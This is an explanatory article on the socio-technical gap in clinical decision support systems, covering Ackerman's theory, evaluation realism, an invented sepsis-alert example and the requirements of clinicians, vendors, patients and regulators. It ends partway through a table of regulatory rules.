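# The socio-technical gap in clinical decision support: what stakeholders need and what clinical settings allow

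## What are clinical decision support systems, and what is the socio-technical gap?

A clinical decision support system (CDSS) is software that uses a patient's data to give a clinician alerts, risk estimates or advice about that patient. Examples include a pop-up warning that two drugs interact and a score for the chance that a ward patient will deteriorate overnight. The clinician still makes the decision. Many of these systems do well in testing but disappoint in use. Clinicians ignore them or dismiss their alerts, and some hospitals withdraw them. Researchers in human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers, attribute part of this problem to the socio-technical gap, which is the divide between what people need from a system in their setting and what the system can technically support.

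Computer-based clinical decision support systems date back to the 1970s. According to *An overview of clinical decision support systems*, the early ones connected poorly to other systems, took a lot of time and often stayed within academic projects. Some were accurate. A program for diagnosing abdominal pain, introduced at Leeds in 1971, was correct in 91.8% of cases, compared with 79.6% for the clinicians. But to use a stand-alone program, a doctor had to stop work, switch to another machine or screen and type in data that was often already recorded.

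The electronic health record (EHR) removed much of that typing. It is the digital patient record that most decision support now reads from and appears in, though *Benefits of Clinical Decision Support Systems*, a review of systems for chronic disease, notes that stand-alone systems survive. *Cooperative Documentation* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2012) describes in detail one such record at a large teaching hospital in the American Midwest, where Zhou observed staff for more than 750 hours over 18 months. The record held notes by emergency doctors, ward doctors, nurses and social workers, and it pulled in laboratory results and medications. It also had a "problem list", a shared summary of each patient's diagnoses, procedures, drugs and allergies. Part of the record was free text and part was structured, meaning that staff entered it in a fixed format. A simple program can match a code against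 a table but can do very little with free text. The hospital moved allergies and medications to structured entry early, because electronic ordering and prescribing depended on it.

### From patient data to advice

The traditional CDSS compares the patient's characteristics with a store of clinical knowledge, mostly IF-THEN rules that experts have written. For example, when a doctor orders the antibiotic clarithromycin for a patient who takes simvastatin, a cholesterol drug, the system checks the new order and the coded medication list against a table of dangerous combinations. The table includes this pair because together the drugs raise the risk of muscle damage. The doctor sees a pop-up with the names of the two drugs, the hazard, and buttons to cancel the order or override the warning. The alert doesn't estimate how likely harm is for this particular patient unless somebody has written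 further rules to do so.

With a machine-learned risk score, nobody writes the rule. Developers take the records of past patients whose outcomes they know and fit a model to them. In one of the simplest versions, logistic regression, the model multiplies each input *x* (age, pulse, a blood lactate result) by a weight *w* learned from the past records, adds the products to a constant *b*, and converts the total into a probability:

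p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ))

A total of −1.4 gives a probability of about 0.20. The clinician may see "20%", a colour, or nothing until the score crosses a threshold the hospital chose. Larger models, such as neural networks, replace the weighted sum with millions of operations that no one can follow by eye.

Explanation methods address that opacity by showing why a model gave an output. A common one uses Shapley values, which split the difference between a patient's score and the average score into a share for each input. An input's share is the average change in the score when that input is added to the others, taken over every order in which the inputs could be added. A clinician might see, for example, that lactate added nine percentage points to the score and age added four.

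A language-model assistant takes in the clinician's question, usually with parts of the record attached, and sometimes with passages from clinical guidelines that a search step has fetched. The model computes a probability for every possible next word or word fragment, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats the step until the answer is complete. The clinician gets prose, such as a summary of the admission, some possible diagnoses or a proposed plan. Unlike the drug-interaction rule, the assistant can work with free text. However, the same question can produce a different answer the next time, and a pharmacist has no short list of rules to check.

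### Ackerman's argument

The theory of the gap began outside medicine, in Computer-Supported Cooperative Work (CSCW), the field that studies how groups work together through computers. *The Intellectual Challenge of CSCW* (Ackerman, 2000) describes some findings that the field had come to treat as assumptions after a decade of observing people in offices, control rooms and trading floors. Exceptions are normal, and roles are informal and shift during the day. Information loses context when it passes from one group to another, and people are reluctant to do extra work when someone else benefits.

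Ackerman summarised human activity as flexible, nuanced and dependent on context, and technical systems as "rigid and brittle". Nobody knew how to build a system that fully supported the social world these studies described. Ackerman defined the gap as the one between "what we know we must support socially and what we can support technically". *Communication and Collaboration from a CSCW Perspective* (Ackerman, 1997), an earlier sketch of the argument, had already drawn the practical consequence that every successful system has to relax at least one of the field's assumptions about how people work. A tension therefore remains between systems that work technically and systems that an organisation can accept.

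The hospital problem list is a clinical example of the finding about rewards. Primary care clinicians told Zhou and colleagues that they used the list for every patient. The specialists relied on their own detailed notes and saw the list as duplicate work, so some of the people with the most precise information contributed little of it. Zhou and colleagues interviewed only two specialists, but the primary care clinicians complained of the same problem.

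Ackerman's example is a web privacy standard called P3P. Under P3P, a website would declare its data practices in machine-readable form, and the user's browser would compare them with the user's stored preferences. To state those preferences in full, a user would have to decide whether each recipient may have each piece of information. Sorting recipients into groups reduces the work, but groups have exceptions. A professor may withhold a home telephone number from students in general but give it to one honours student who needs a consultation. People make such exceptions all day with little thought, but no interface let them convey these exceptions to software.

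Ackerman identified three causes of the gap in P3P, which he used to illustrate what he considered a general problem. These causes apply to hospitals with little adjustment.

One cause is that systems allow too little nuance. People draw fine distinctions from context and history, while software either lacks the background knowledge or reduces the number of possible states. For example, an infection alert might fire on a fast pulse when the nurse knows that the patient has just climbed the stairs (this example and the two further down are invented). Zhou and colleagues recorded a real case in which a nurse practitioner tidied the problem list by replacing repeated entries for the same illness with a single entry marked "multiple". The duplicates had shown how often the illness recurred, and a colleague objected that five episodes in a month are alarming, while one every other year may not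 be.

Software also lacks social flexibility. People move between roles as the situation requires, but software makes them switch explicitly. In a hypothetical example, a senior nurse takes over a task from a busy doctor after a word in the corridor, and the system keeps sending the alerts to the doctor. *Studying technology use as social practice* describes a real and much more serious case, involving a commercial system for entering medical orders that had been tested extensively before release. During an emergency admission, staff could not override the access privileges that its designers had built in as safety features, even though a child's life was at stake.

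Ackerman's remaining cause is that software leaves too little room for ambiguity. People often leave it unsettled which role they are playing or how much a piece of information means, but software requires a definite state. For example, a doctor might half suspect a clot in the lung, but if the order form requires a diagnosis, the software will then treat the suspicion as a fact. In the hospital that Zhou and colleagues studied, clinicians disagreed about what counted as a "problem". Some listed only lasting diagnoses such as diabetes. Ward doctors tended to list everything from the stay, including dehydration and vomiting, and paediatricians had reason to write "Parents divorced". One physician was uneasy about entering "depression" because an insurer might read it. When the hospital prepared to replace free-text diagnoses with structured ones, a large portion of these psychosocial entries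 was not going to transfer, and clinicians worried about treating patients without them.

That worry had a precedent in the field study *I just don't know why it's gone* (2009), which followed nurses on an inpatient unit before and after computerised order entry was introduced. Beforehand, the nurses kept psychosocial details about patients on paper working documents. Afterwards, they no longer recorded these details on paper or in the digital notes that the planners had intended for them. The change had several interlocking reasons, so the software alone does not explain it.

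### Three objections and Ackerman's replies

Ackerman thought it was out of date to say that designers do not understand the people they design for, as social scientists in the field often had. Systems of the 1980s did force users into explicit roles, and one notorious program, the Coordinator, required people to respond to requests for action. Designers then learned. Ackerman's own question-answering system, Answer Garden, at first divided users into those who ask and experts who answer, but its second version accounted for the fact that everyone does both. Better understanding still did not produce a solution. One research group clearly saw how flexible social conventions are, but its system required users to write those conventions in Lisp, a programming language.

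The reply is convincing for the research prototypes Ackerman had in mind, but less so for commercial clinical software. The designers of the order-entry system in the child's emergency had missed that key staff contribute to an admission in a particular, time-dependent sequence, which an observer on the ward could have told them. So some of what looks like the gap in hospitals may be designers' ignorance of how the work is done, which can be remedied.

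A second group of critics expects new technology to close the gap, either through better machine learning or user modelling, or through a different kind of computer. Ackerman conceded that he could not disprove this, but he pointed out that computer scientists had tried for at least 20 years without success, and he argued for treating the gap as lasting until someone showed otherwise. Advocates of neural networks hoped that systems able to learn would be more flexible. Ackerman accepted that such networks might solve the problem one day, but said that nobody had yet proved they would.

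This argument rests on software's track record, which may not continue, and gives no reason in principle why software could not handle nuance. Ackerman restated the claim in almost the same words in *Why Social Computing Is So Hard*, a talk from 2009 or later, but that also came before today's language models. Researchers still cite the original paper, for instance in *Context Collapse* (2026), on barriers to generative AI at work. Whether language models have changed the answer is now disputed.

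The objection Ackerman found hardest to dismiss is that people will adapt to the technology. The strong version, which he called neo-Taylorism after Frederick Taylor's programme of fitting workers to efficient routines, says people should become more explicit and predictable to suit the machine. The milder version says tools and habits evolve together, as navigators' methods did with the Mercator map. Ackerman agreed that this kind of adaptation will happen, but he thought the gap still mattered, because once everyone has adapted to a technology, people stop noticing it and nobody examines its side effects. His example, borrowed from the critic Neil Postman, was the numerical grading of students.

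Clinicians do adapt. *Workarounds Emerging From Electronic Health Record System Usage* identifies 15 reasons why they work around the record, one of which is to put important data in the wrong field so that colleagues will notice it. Zhou and colleagues found an attending doctor who had typed a warning in capitals at the top of a problem list, telling others never to prescribe controlled drugs to that patient. This works well for human readers but is a hazard for decision support, because a rule that checks the proper field will find nothing there. Such workarounds can therefore widen the socio-technical gap for later software even while closing it between colleagues.

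### First-order approximations

If the gap will last, designers need ways to work within it. Ackerman called these first-order approximations, borrowing the term from fluid dynamics. They are workable designs that solve part of a specific problem, with known trade-offs. A system can deliberately meet only some social requirements, as e-mail does. It can include a channel such as chat so that people can settle exceptions among themselves. It can also replace a social mechanism with a new one. Ackerman's example was a video link that blurs the picture enough to show that a colleague is in the room without showing what the colleague is doing.

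Ackerman also asked when a system can successfully ignore nuance and context, and researchers have since adapted this question to evaluate individual AI models. In decision support, the answer must depend on the task. Checking a dose against a drug's absolute maximum requires little context, while predicting which patient will deteriorate probably requires a lot.

Of Ackerman's approximations, the closest to a CDSS is a system that gives advice but neither requires the user to act nor acts on the user's behalf. For P3P, he proposed "privacy critics", small programs that would warn users of problems, such as consumer complaints about a website, and leave the choice to them. Users could switch off any critic, and no single critic would have to be right about everything. Such advice becomes one more resource in the user's surroundings, but only if users can judge how good it is.

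Most decision support appears to fit this description, but some fits it poorly. A pop-up that blocks the screen until the clinician clicks a reason for overriding it requires action, and a "20%" shown without explanation gives the clinician little to judge.

American law contains a similar condition. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some decision support as medical devices, and FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out four criteria that a software function must meet to fall outside that category. It must not process medical images, or signals such as a heart tracing. It must work with medical information, and it must support or provide recommendations to a health professional. Fourth, it must let the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they are not meant to rely primarily on it. Whether a clinician can do this depends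 on the setting as well as the software. An emergency doctor in the hospital that Zhou and colleagues studied might have only a few seconds to glance at a patient's most critical problems.

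## How is the gap defined for one system in one clinical use?

Ackerman wrote about groups and software in general. Applying the idea to a particular CDSS requires naming the people, the task and the setting. *Rethinking Model Evaluation as Narrowing the Socio-Technical Gap* (Liao and Xiao, 2023) turned Ackerman's idea into a programme for evaluating AI models. *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Gambetti, Han and colleagues, 2025) extended that programme to clinical decision support.

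### Two goals and two kinds of realism

Liao and Xiao wrote about language models. Companies build very different products on the same few models and often choose a model by its scores on standard tests, which don't show whether it will do what a product's users need. Liao and Xiao proposed treating each evaluation as one of Ackerman's first-order approximations, here a stand-in for what people need.

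They set two goals. The first is to study people's needs, values and activities in each use case, and to turn the results into something evaluators can use, such as a list of typical use cases and their requirements. Without this study, evaluators have to guess what to measure. The second is to develop evaluations that give valid and reliable evidence of how far a model meets those needs.

Liao and Xiao grade an evaluation on context realism, which is how closely its task resembles real use of the system, and on human requirement realism, which is how closely its measure reflects what the people involved need. The idea comes from the social sciences, where McGrath asked how closely the situation in which researchers gather evidence resembles the one to which they want to apply it.

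One example is a model that summarises old emails and chats so that a user can write the next message. The user needs a summary that covers the important points, is easy to understand and helps with the reply. A common benchmark compares the model's summary of a news article with a summary sentence written by a journalist. Neither the material nor the measure is very realistic, because news articles differ from chats and similarity to one sentence captures none of the three needs well. Asking people to rate summaries for fluency and coherence improves the measure, but the raters still aren't using the summaries to write a reply. A field study with real users is the most realistic option and usually the most expensive.

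The two kinds of realism can be seen separately in tests of a model for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. According to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, a widely used sepsis model from the record-system company Epic reportedly identified high-risk patients in 87% of cases. The figure fell to 63% on data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and to 53% on data from before anyone ordered a blood culture. The lower figures come from tests with more context realism, because they are closer to the task that matters, which is warning a doctor who doesn't already know.

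Improving human requirement realism requires a different measure. A usual measure for such models is the AUC, the chance that the model scores a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it. Kshatri (2026), an emergency physician, argues in the letter *From AUC to Action* that emergency department leaders need to know whether the alert brings earlier recognition and faster appropriate antibiotics, with a tolerable number of alerts and no increase in overtreatment or inequity. A hospital could compute the AUC on its own live patients, with excellent context realism, and still not measure any of these outcomes.

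Both kinds of realism assume a use case, a term that Liao and Xiao admit they left under-defined. In *Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice*, Hutchinson, Rostamzadeh and colleagues (2022) explain why the use case matters by comparing a model to a drinking glass, since one that is good for a toddler is not good for serving wine to one's boss. "Predicting sepsis" is likewise too broad to be a use case for a CDSS. The use case has to name the decision, the user, the moment and the patient group. Published work often leaves these open. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence for Early Sepsis Prediction Using Dynamic Clinical Data*, a systematic review, found that the literature is inconsistent about who receives an alert, what score should trigger escalation and whether staff can manage the number of alerts.

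### The 2025 definition

Gambetti and colleagues reviewed 31 studies in which people evaluated a CDSS's explanations, and they attributed the frictions they found to the socio-technical gap. They say stakeholder requirements must be mapped to the concrete use case, and "the smaller the mismatch, the smaller the sociotechnical gap". A hospital can use this definition to check one product requirement by requirement, which is more practical than working from a general remark about rigid computers and flexible people.

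However, the survey by Gambetti and colleagues uses the two realisms differently from Liao and Xiao. Liao and Xiao use them to grade evaluations, so a trial can have high or low context realism, but a doctor's wish for fewer alarms can't. Gambetti and colleagues keep the two goals but attach one of the realisms to each. They call identifying stakeholders and their requirements "human requirement realism", and developing evaluation methods "context realism". Later, in the definition, they use "context realism" to mean the use case.

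They credit this pair of ideas to Liao and Varshney's (2021) chapter *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)*, which uses neither term. The chapter does contain an earlier form of the idea, a warning that an artificial task, such as guessing a model's output from its explanation, may not predict whether the explanation improves real decisions.

The changed labels could mislead a hospital buyer into reading "high context realism" as "small gap" and assuming that a system is good because the study of it was good. Realism describes how good the evidence about a system is, and it can vary independently of the gap, which describes the system itself. For example, a very realistic field study may find that a CDSS fails nearly everyone on the ward.

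Read literally, the definition also leaves out the system, because it compares requirements only with the use case. A doctor's wish not to be told about patients who are already on treatment fits the use case, but the software may still fail to meet it. Comparing the requirements with what the system does in that use case fixes this problem. The gap for one CDSS is then the set of requirements that it fails to meet in its deployment context, meaning the real setting with its staff, workload, data, equipment and rules.

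Even the repaired version is broader than Ackerman's definition, because it includes oversights that a programmer could quickly fix as well as what technology cannot support. *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026), on how practitioners evaluate products built on language models, uses the term differently, for the divide between what people can measure technically and what matters in actual use. That divide is a weakness of evaluations and is much closer to what the two realisms describe.

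### An invented sepsis alert

Suppose a hospital installs a sepsis alert (the example and its numbers are invented). The software reads vital signs and laboratory results from the EHR and computes a risk score. When the score crosses a threshold, a pop-up appears the next time a doctor opens the patient's chart. The decision is whether to take blood cultures and start antibiotics, the user is the doctor on duty, the moment is just after the score crosses the threshold, and the patients are adults on general wards.

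| Requirement | Stakeholder | Fact of the setting | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| No alerts about patients already on treatment for sepsis | Ward doctor | Many patients arrive from the emergency department with antibiotics running | The pop-up appears every time a doctor opens their charts |
| Alert the nurse who is looking after the patient | Ward nurse | Nurses swap patients during the shift and note it on a whiteboard | Only the doctor gets the alert |
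| Warn before the patient is visibly worse | Ward doctor | At night, nurses write vital signs on paper and enter them after the round | The score depends on readings that are up to two hours old |
| Miss as few cases as possible | Head of patient safety | One doctor covers four wards at night | A low threshold produces more alerts than the doctor can check |
| No unnecessary antibiotics | Patient | A doctor without time for an examination treats on the strength of the alert | Some patients without an infection get antibiotics |

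Parts of the table match what clinical staff have reported. Hijjawi and Ssentongo (2026), in *Evaluation of sepsis CDS tool knowledge and utilization among graduate medical trainees*, surveyed trainee doctors at a Pennsylvania hospital about its sepsis alert and a linked treatment adviser. Of the 67 who found at least one of the tools unhelpful, 46 complained of alerts for patients who were already on treatment. Only 92 of 673 trainees answered the survey, so annoyed doctors may be overrepresented. In an example of late data entry, a sepsis coordinator quoted in *Sepsis Diagnostic Excellence* described staff who gave antibiotics but scanned them five minutes later, which made the hospital miss its official target.

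The table shows where the alert fails, but the 2025 definition also speaks of a smaller or larger mismatch, and for that it supplies no unit and no weights. Imagine that 1,000 patients pass through the wards in a month and 50 of them develop sepsis. With a low threshold, the alert misses 5 of these 50 and flags 300 patients who don't have sepsis. With a high threshold, it misses 15 and flags 100. If one missed case counts as much as *w* false alerts, the total mismatch on these two requirements is:

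low threshold: 5w + 300

high threshold: 15w + 100

The two totals are equal when *w* is 20. A head of patient safety who thinks a missed case is as bad as 100 false alerts will find the gap smaller at the low threshold (800 against 1,600). An overworked night doctor who sets *w* at 10 will find it smaller at the high threshold (250 against 350). They disagree about which threshold gives the smaller gap even though they agree on every fact about the alert.

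The definition works without weights when a change helps with some requirements and harms none. Silencing the alert for patients on effective treatment may be such a change. Otherwise, somebody has to choose the weights. Gambetti and colleagues say only that stakeholders' requirements often diverge and that the trade-offs need negotiation.

*When Stakeholder-centric Requirements Engineering is Not Enough* (Karper, Tamburri and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from an energy company. The researchers helped the company plan the replacement of its old emissions-reporting software and drew up 105 requirements with 14 stakeholders. Fewer than a fifth of the requirements received the same priority rating from at least 80% of the stakeholders. To combine the ratings, the researchers counted the one German user four times, to balance four Dutch users, and gave management the same total weight as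 all the users together. These choices are defensible, but others might have produced a different list.

People may not agree on whether a mismatch exists. Karper and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. Alpha was 0.94 on whether people understood the requirements but 0.45 on whether the existing software already met them, and no requirement got a unanimous answer on the second question. Some of this disagreement may have arisen because countries ran different applications. A hospital could easily have the same problem if its wards use the same alert in different ways.

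Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021), in *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, doubt that there is always a correct weight to find. Two values can matter about equally yet share no common measure, and the stakeholders who hold them differ in interests and power. Dobbe and colleagues conclude that weighing such values is a political matter that calls for deliberation. Even a hospital that names no weight implies one when it sets a threshold. If it picks the high threshold in the example, it acts as if one missed case mattered less than 20 false alerts.

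One way to decide whose requirements count is by authority. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a paper on software written by AI agents, defines stakeholders as the people authorised to judge the software's behaviour and resolve trade-offs. This gives a clear answer, but in a hospital it would probably favour managers over night nurses and patients. *Sociotechnical Challenges of Machine Learning in Healthcare and Social Welfare* (Reinmund, Kunze and Jirotka, 2026) describes this risk. When the people with authority are far from the point of care, they may decide early what the model predicts, with long-term savings in mind, and leave frontline staff with a tool that doesn't answer their question.

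### Three kinds of mismatch

A mismatch can arise because nobody found out about the requirement, because the developers knew about it but did not build it, or because they built it but the clinical setting kept it from working. The invented alert has an example of each.

The developers did not learn that doctors wanted no pop-up for patients on treatment, because they interviewed managers, who never see the pop-up. Asking the doctors would fix this, but the definition gives developers little reason to ask, because it counts only recorded requirements. A developer who talks to fewer people lists fewer requirements in the table, so the gap looks smaller. In 19 of the 31 studies that Gambetti and colleagues reviewed, the developers did not gather clinicians' feedback before building the system.

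Asking more people helps only up to a point. Krentsel and colleagues argue that people often discover a requirement when software violates it. In their example, someone realizes that refunds need human approval only after an AI agent has processed its first four-figure refund. The hospital therefore needs to revise its requirements table after the system goes live, and a longer table may mean only that the hospital has learned more.

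At a planning meeting, the nurses did ask for their own alerts, but the developers did not build them because no database records who has swapped patients with whom. This example is the closest of the three to Ackerman's original gap, since the software would need an explicit record of an arrangement that nurses make in passing. But a requirement can also remain unbuilt for reasons that have little to do with the limits of technology, such as when it costs too much or a manager overrules it.

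The early warning the developers built worked on past records, in which every reading carried the time a nurse took it. On the night shift, the readings arrive late, so the warning does too. The hospital could give nurses a device for entering vital signs at the bedside, or the developers could make the software flag scores based on old readings.

Krentsel and colleagues make a similar distinction for software in general. Their requirement gap is the difference between what stakeholders want and what the written requirements state, and their model gap is the difference between the assumed and the real environment. The wish for silence falls under the requirement gap and the late readings fall under the model gap. They add an evaluation gap, in which a program passes its tests despite violating a written requirement. The nurses' request would belong there only if the specification included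 it and the tests failed to detect that the program did not meet it. If the developers left the request out of the specification, it is part of the requirement gap.

Reinmund and colleagues draw a similar division from studies of care work, including more than 100 hours of observation at an English organisation that used machine learning to prevent falls among older people. They argue that earlier accounts blamed either designers' poor understanding of social life or the limits of technology, and neglected what users do with a tool. For example, staff may set a risk score aside because they notice something about the patient that the model cannot account for.

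Real mismatches can be hard to classify. The Pennsylvania alert let doctors record why a patient needed no sepsis treatment, but the choices did not include "already being treated", which about a third of the dissatisfied trainees wanted. The survey can't show whether the designers never heard this request or heard it and left it out. Selecting one of the listed reasons also silenced the alert for a time, but nothing on the screen indicated this, and 36 of the 80 trainees who knew the alert were unaware that they could suppress it. A hospital that thinks the function is useful but the setting is too busy for doctors to learn it will arrange more training, while one that thinks nobody elicited the need for options to state what they do will change the wording on the screen.

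## What do different stakeholders require, and where do they disagree?

The table for the invented sepsis alert assigned each requirement to one group. In real projects, two groups may also use the same word for different requirements. Clinicians and developers at a Swiss hospital agreed that their new system should be explainable, but didn't discover that they meant different things until they had a screen in front of them.

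### Clinicians and developers in Zurich

Bienefeld, Boss and colleagues (2023), in *Solving the explainable AI conundrum by bridging clinicians’ needs and developers’ goals*, followed the design of a CDSS for a 12-bed neurological intensive care unit at University Hospital Zurich. The system estimated the chance that a patient with bleeding around the brain from a burst aneurysm would develop delayed cerebral ischaemia within the next 48 hours. In this condition, part of the brain gets too little blood.

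The developers trained two models on the records of 143 patients, 48% of whom had the complication. One model used what doctors knew at admission, such as the patient's age and the severity of the bleed. The other used blood tests and updated its estimate as new results arrived. The system averaged the two estimates and achieved an AUC of about 0.75, which is useful but far from perfect.

The research ran from October 2020 to December 2021 and began with an online survey of 95 doctors and nurses (89% of those invited). They watched a video about the planned system, read about a patient with ambiguous symptoms and said how they would assess the risk. Their average intention to use the system was 6.4 on a seven-point scale. Gender, profession and experience explained less than 2% of the variation in intention, while expectations about the system's performance and the effort of using it explained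 a further 16%.

Three clinicians and three developers then met for a 90-minute focus group. The clinicians said they would have to judge a high score within minutes because these patients can deteriorate quickly. Finally, the researchers held eleven interviews. In seven of them, clinicians thought aloud as they worked through a prototype.

The prototype showed the risk score, a chart of the risk over time and the Shapley values of the inputs. The developers had added the Shapley values because they believed that clinicians must understand what the model is doing, but the clinicians wanted to know whether the result was clinically plausible. One senior doctor accepted the overall score and the factors from admission but had no use for the heatmap of blood-test contributions, saying "I am not a mathematician". If the chart showed a high risk on 30 November, this doctor wanted to know whether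 the team had ordered a scan that day and whether the patient went on to develop the complication. To check this, the clinicians had to open the EHR separately, because its closed design prevented the developers from connecting the two systems.

The groups also trusted different evidence. The developers relied on the data, from which the model had selected the most relevant factors, while the clinicians relied on what they observed in the patient. One clinician pointed out that the system "cannot see, hear, or touch the patient", so it would not notice that somebody could no longer move an arm. A junior doctor asked for a place to enter such findings so that the model could combine them with the rest of the data.

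They also disagreed about the purpose of machine learning. The developers hoped to discover unknown patterns, while the clinicians said they would trust only a system that relied on established medical knowledge. A junior doctor was comfortable with the severity scores but suspected that the link with white blood cells was a random correlation. This caution was also statistically reasonable, given about 60 candidate inputs and only 143 patients. A senior doctor had similar doubts about creatinine, a marker of kidney function, but then asked, "But what if the machine was indeed correct?" Creatinine would then be a new warning sign.

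The model could not provide some of what the clinicians asked for. The senior doctor who disliked the heatmap also wanted to know whether the risk would fall after a dose of mannitol, which lowers pressure inside the skull. The developers could have let doctors change an input and see how the score changed, but Bienefeld and colleagues considered this feature potentially misleading. The model had learned only correlations, so lowering the creatinine value on the screen might reduce the score even if treating the kidneys did nothing for the brain. Meeting the doctor's requirement would take a model of cause and effect, not just better interviews to identify it.

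Requiring plausibility can also make a system less useful, because a system that only confirms what doctors already believe adds little. Bienefeld and colleagues cite a sepsis system whose alerts had to wait until symptoms appeared, because clinicians did not trust it before then. The delay lost some of the early warning that a hospital would buy such a system to get.

The study covers one hospital and one system, which nobody in the study used to treat a patient. Its developers were a data scientist, a designer and two software engineers. The total of 112 participants adds together the survey, the focus group and the interviews, so it may count some people more than once. In each comparison, the developers' views come from one focus group and at most four interviews. A different team, perhaps one with a doctor among its programmers, might have held other views.

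The clinicians' side has wider support. *Re-focusing explainability in medicine* (Arbelaez Ossa, Starke and colleagues, 2022) cites surveys in which physicians wanted to know which clinical features mattered, where the model was designed to work, what its output meant for the patient and how uncertain it was. One example is an algorithm that distinguishes melanoma from harmless moles well if the photographs are good. A doctor who knows this can disregard the result for a blurred picture, and learning the algorithm's mathematics would not change that decision.

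### Vendors and hospitals

The Zurich developers worked alongside their system's future users, but hospitals that buy decision support are further from its makers. The most detailed fieldwork on that relationship is American. Between December 2007 and May 2011, Ash, Sittig and colleagues (*Multiple perspectives on clinical decision support*, 2015) studied five vendors and ten clinical organisations, half of them inpatient and half outpatient. They interviewed 191 people and spent 268 hours observing clinical sites. Two of the vendors sold EHRs, and the other three sold the drug databases, reference works and ready-made sets of orders that hospitals load into them.

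Hospitals, content vendors and EHR vendors all wanted decision support to fit clinicians' work. They agreed that it needs careful upkeep and staff who understand both medicine and software, and that the three groups should talk to each other more. But each group believed the others misunderstood its work. Hospitals did not see how much effort went into producing content, content vendors did not see how much effort hospitals spent modifying it, and EHR vendors did not see how hard it was to fit the same content into several different EHRs.

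Hospitals and EHR vendors disagreed about who was responsible for the problems. Clinical staff complained constantly that commercial EHRs were hard to use, while vendors said they were paying far more attention to usability than before. Staff had mixed opinions of the vendors' training, and vendors said customers were reluctant to pay for it. Some hospitals struggled to measure how well their decision support performed. One blamed its vendor's proprietary data format, and others suspected that their vendor preferred to sell them reports. However, one vendor had offered free analysis tools for years, and few customers had used them.

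Stakeholders also disagreed about adaptation. Hospital staff resented having to modify even basic content to suit local routines. An employee of a content vendor saw this as customers "fighting the product" to match an ideal workflow they had in mind. Both descriptions may be accurate, because a vendor needs a product it can sell to many hospitals, each of which needs it to fit its own wards.

The vendors also doubted their customers' motives. One representative said most of the decision support in use helped hospitals get paid, and others reported little demand for products that only improved quality or safety. Vendors have an interest in blaming the buyer, but hospital managers do have to justify the expense. *Stakeholder perspectives towards diagnostic artificial intelligence* (Kuo, Freethy and colleagues, 2024) combined 44 interview, focus-group and observation studies, in which clinicians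 and healthcare leaders named economic benefit as a key condition for lasting adoption. One senior manager said guidelines called for proof of such a benefit within 12 months and doubted that the product in question could provide it. Managers also have to run many products at once. In one of the studies, a hospital reduced later costs by setting up a common platform and requiring every supplier to adapt its software to it.

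The fieldwork by Ash and colleagues largely predates the machine-learned scores that hospitals now buy, and some of the complaints may have faded since. Ash and colleagues also did not interview patients or regulators.

### Patients

Researchers have studied patients less than clinicians. Of the 44 studies that Kuo and colleagues combined, 20 concentrated on clinicians and only eight on patients, and many concerned hypothetical systems. Still, the patients' answers were fairly consistent. They wanted high accuracy, a human who makes the final decision, and a chance to ask questions and be reassured. They wanted to choose whether AI plays a part in their care and whether a clinician reviews its result. They also wanted developers to train the AI on data from people like them, and hospitals to keep their own data secure. Some thought patients should help develop the systems.

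They also worried about money. Some expected to pay for AI directly or through higher insurance premiums ("get your chequebook out"), and one feared that insurers would cover only what the AI had found. Their suspicion about payment has some basis. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) describes a pilot by Medicare, the American public insurer for older people, in which AI helps decide whether to approve care in advance. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and the approval rate rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed them. The vendors' pay depends partly on the savings from denials. This is an insurer's tool, not a CDSS, but a patient may see little difference.

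*Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* (Hekler and Buettner, 2026) brings together several studies that seem to disagree about whether patients value accuracy or explanation more. In a dermatology survey that inferred patients' priorities from a series of choices, explainability accounted for 26.6% of the decision and diagnostic accuracy for 20.6%. The gap was wider among patients who had used AI before (29.5% against 16.0%). But when British citizens' juries had to choose between a more accurate system and a more explainable one, 86% to 92% of jurors preferred accuracy in healthcare, though they preferred explanation in other fields, such as criminal justice.

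The form of the question probably accounts for some of this. A survey that asks people to choose among options with several features measures how much each feature matters only within the range offered, so accuracy will seem unimportant if all the options are fairly accurate. The juries had to give up some accuracy to get explainability, or the reverse. Another survey that Hekler and Buettner cite suggests that patients care about both. In that survey, 57.8% of participants were uncomfortable with a system that was more than 98% accurate but that nobody could explain, and 76.6% were uncomfortable when the accuracy was 90%. Higher accuracy reduced discomfort, but most participants were still uncomfortable. A hospital therefore can't base the design of its CDSS on a general claim that patients prefer accuracy or explainability.

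Patients also want explanations that developers don't usually offer. Arbelaez Ossa and colleagues draw on the idea that patients should be able to contest a decision, which requires knowing how the system uses personal data, whether it may be biased, how well it performs and how much it contributed to the decision. When the system advises a doctor, the patient normally hears this from the doctor, who can pass on only what the doctor understands. An accuracy figure with a confidence interval would describe the system's performance, but most patients would not know whether that figure should affect their treatment.

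Patients may object to AI in their care even when its output is well explained. In a Pew survey of 11,004 American adults, 60% were uncomfortable with a health provider relying on AI for diagnosis and treatment. Hekler and Buettner also cite experiments in which trust and willingness to follow treatment fell when AI assisted the physician, and fell further when AI acted alone. These findings concern attitudes to AI in general, which may change as patients gain experience with particular systems.

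### Regulators

Regulators act partly on behalf of patients, but most of what they ask a CDSS to disclose goes to professionals. Three sets of rules stand out. FDA guidance explains the four criteria that keep decision support outside device regulation. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) runs the US certification programme for health software, which hospitals rely on to take part in some Medicare programmes. The EU's AI Act classes most healthcare AI as high-risk.

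| Rules | What users should be able to see | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| FDA guidance (US) | Intended use, users and patients; required inputs and their quality; a plain-language account of the algorithm, its data and its validation; relevant facts about the individual patient, including missing or corrupted inputs | Final since January 2026, but not binding |
| ONC certification (US) | 31 "source attributes" of a predictive tool, including its developer and funder, intended use, known risks, training data, validation, performance and upkeep | In force since January 2025; ONC has removed the requirement with effect from 28 December 2026 |
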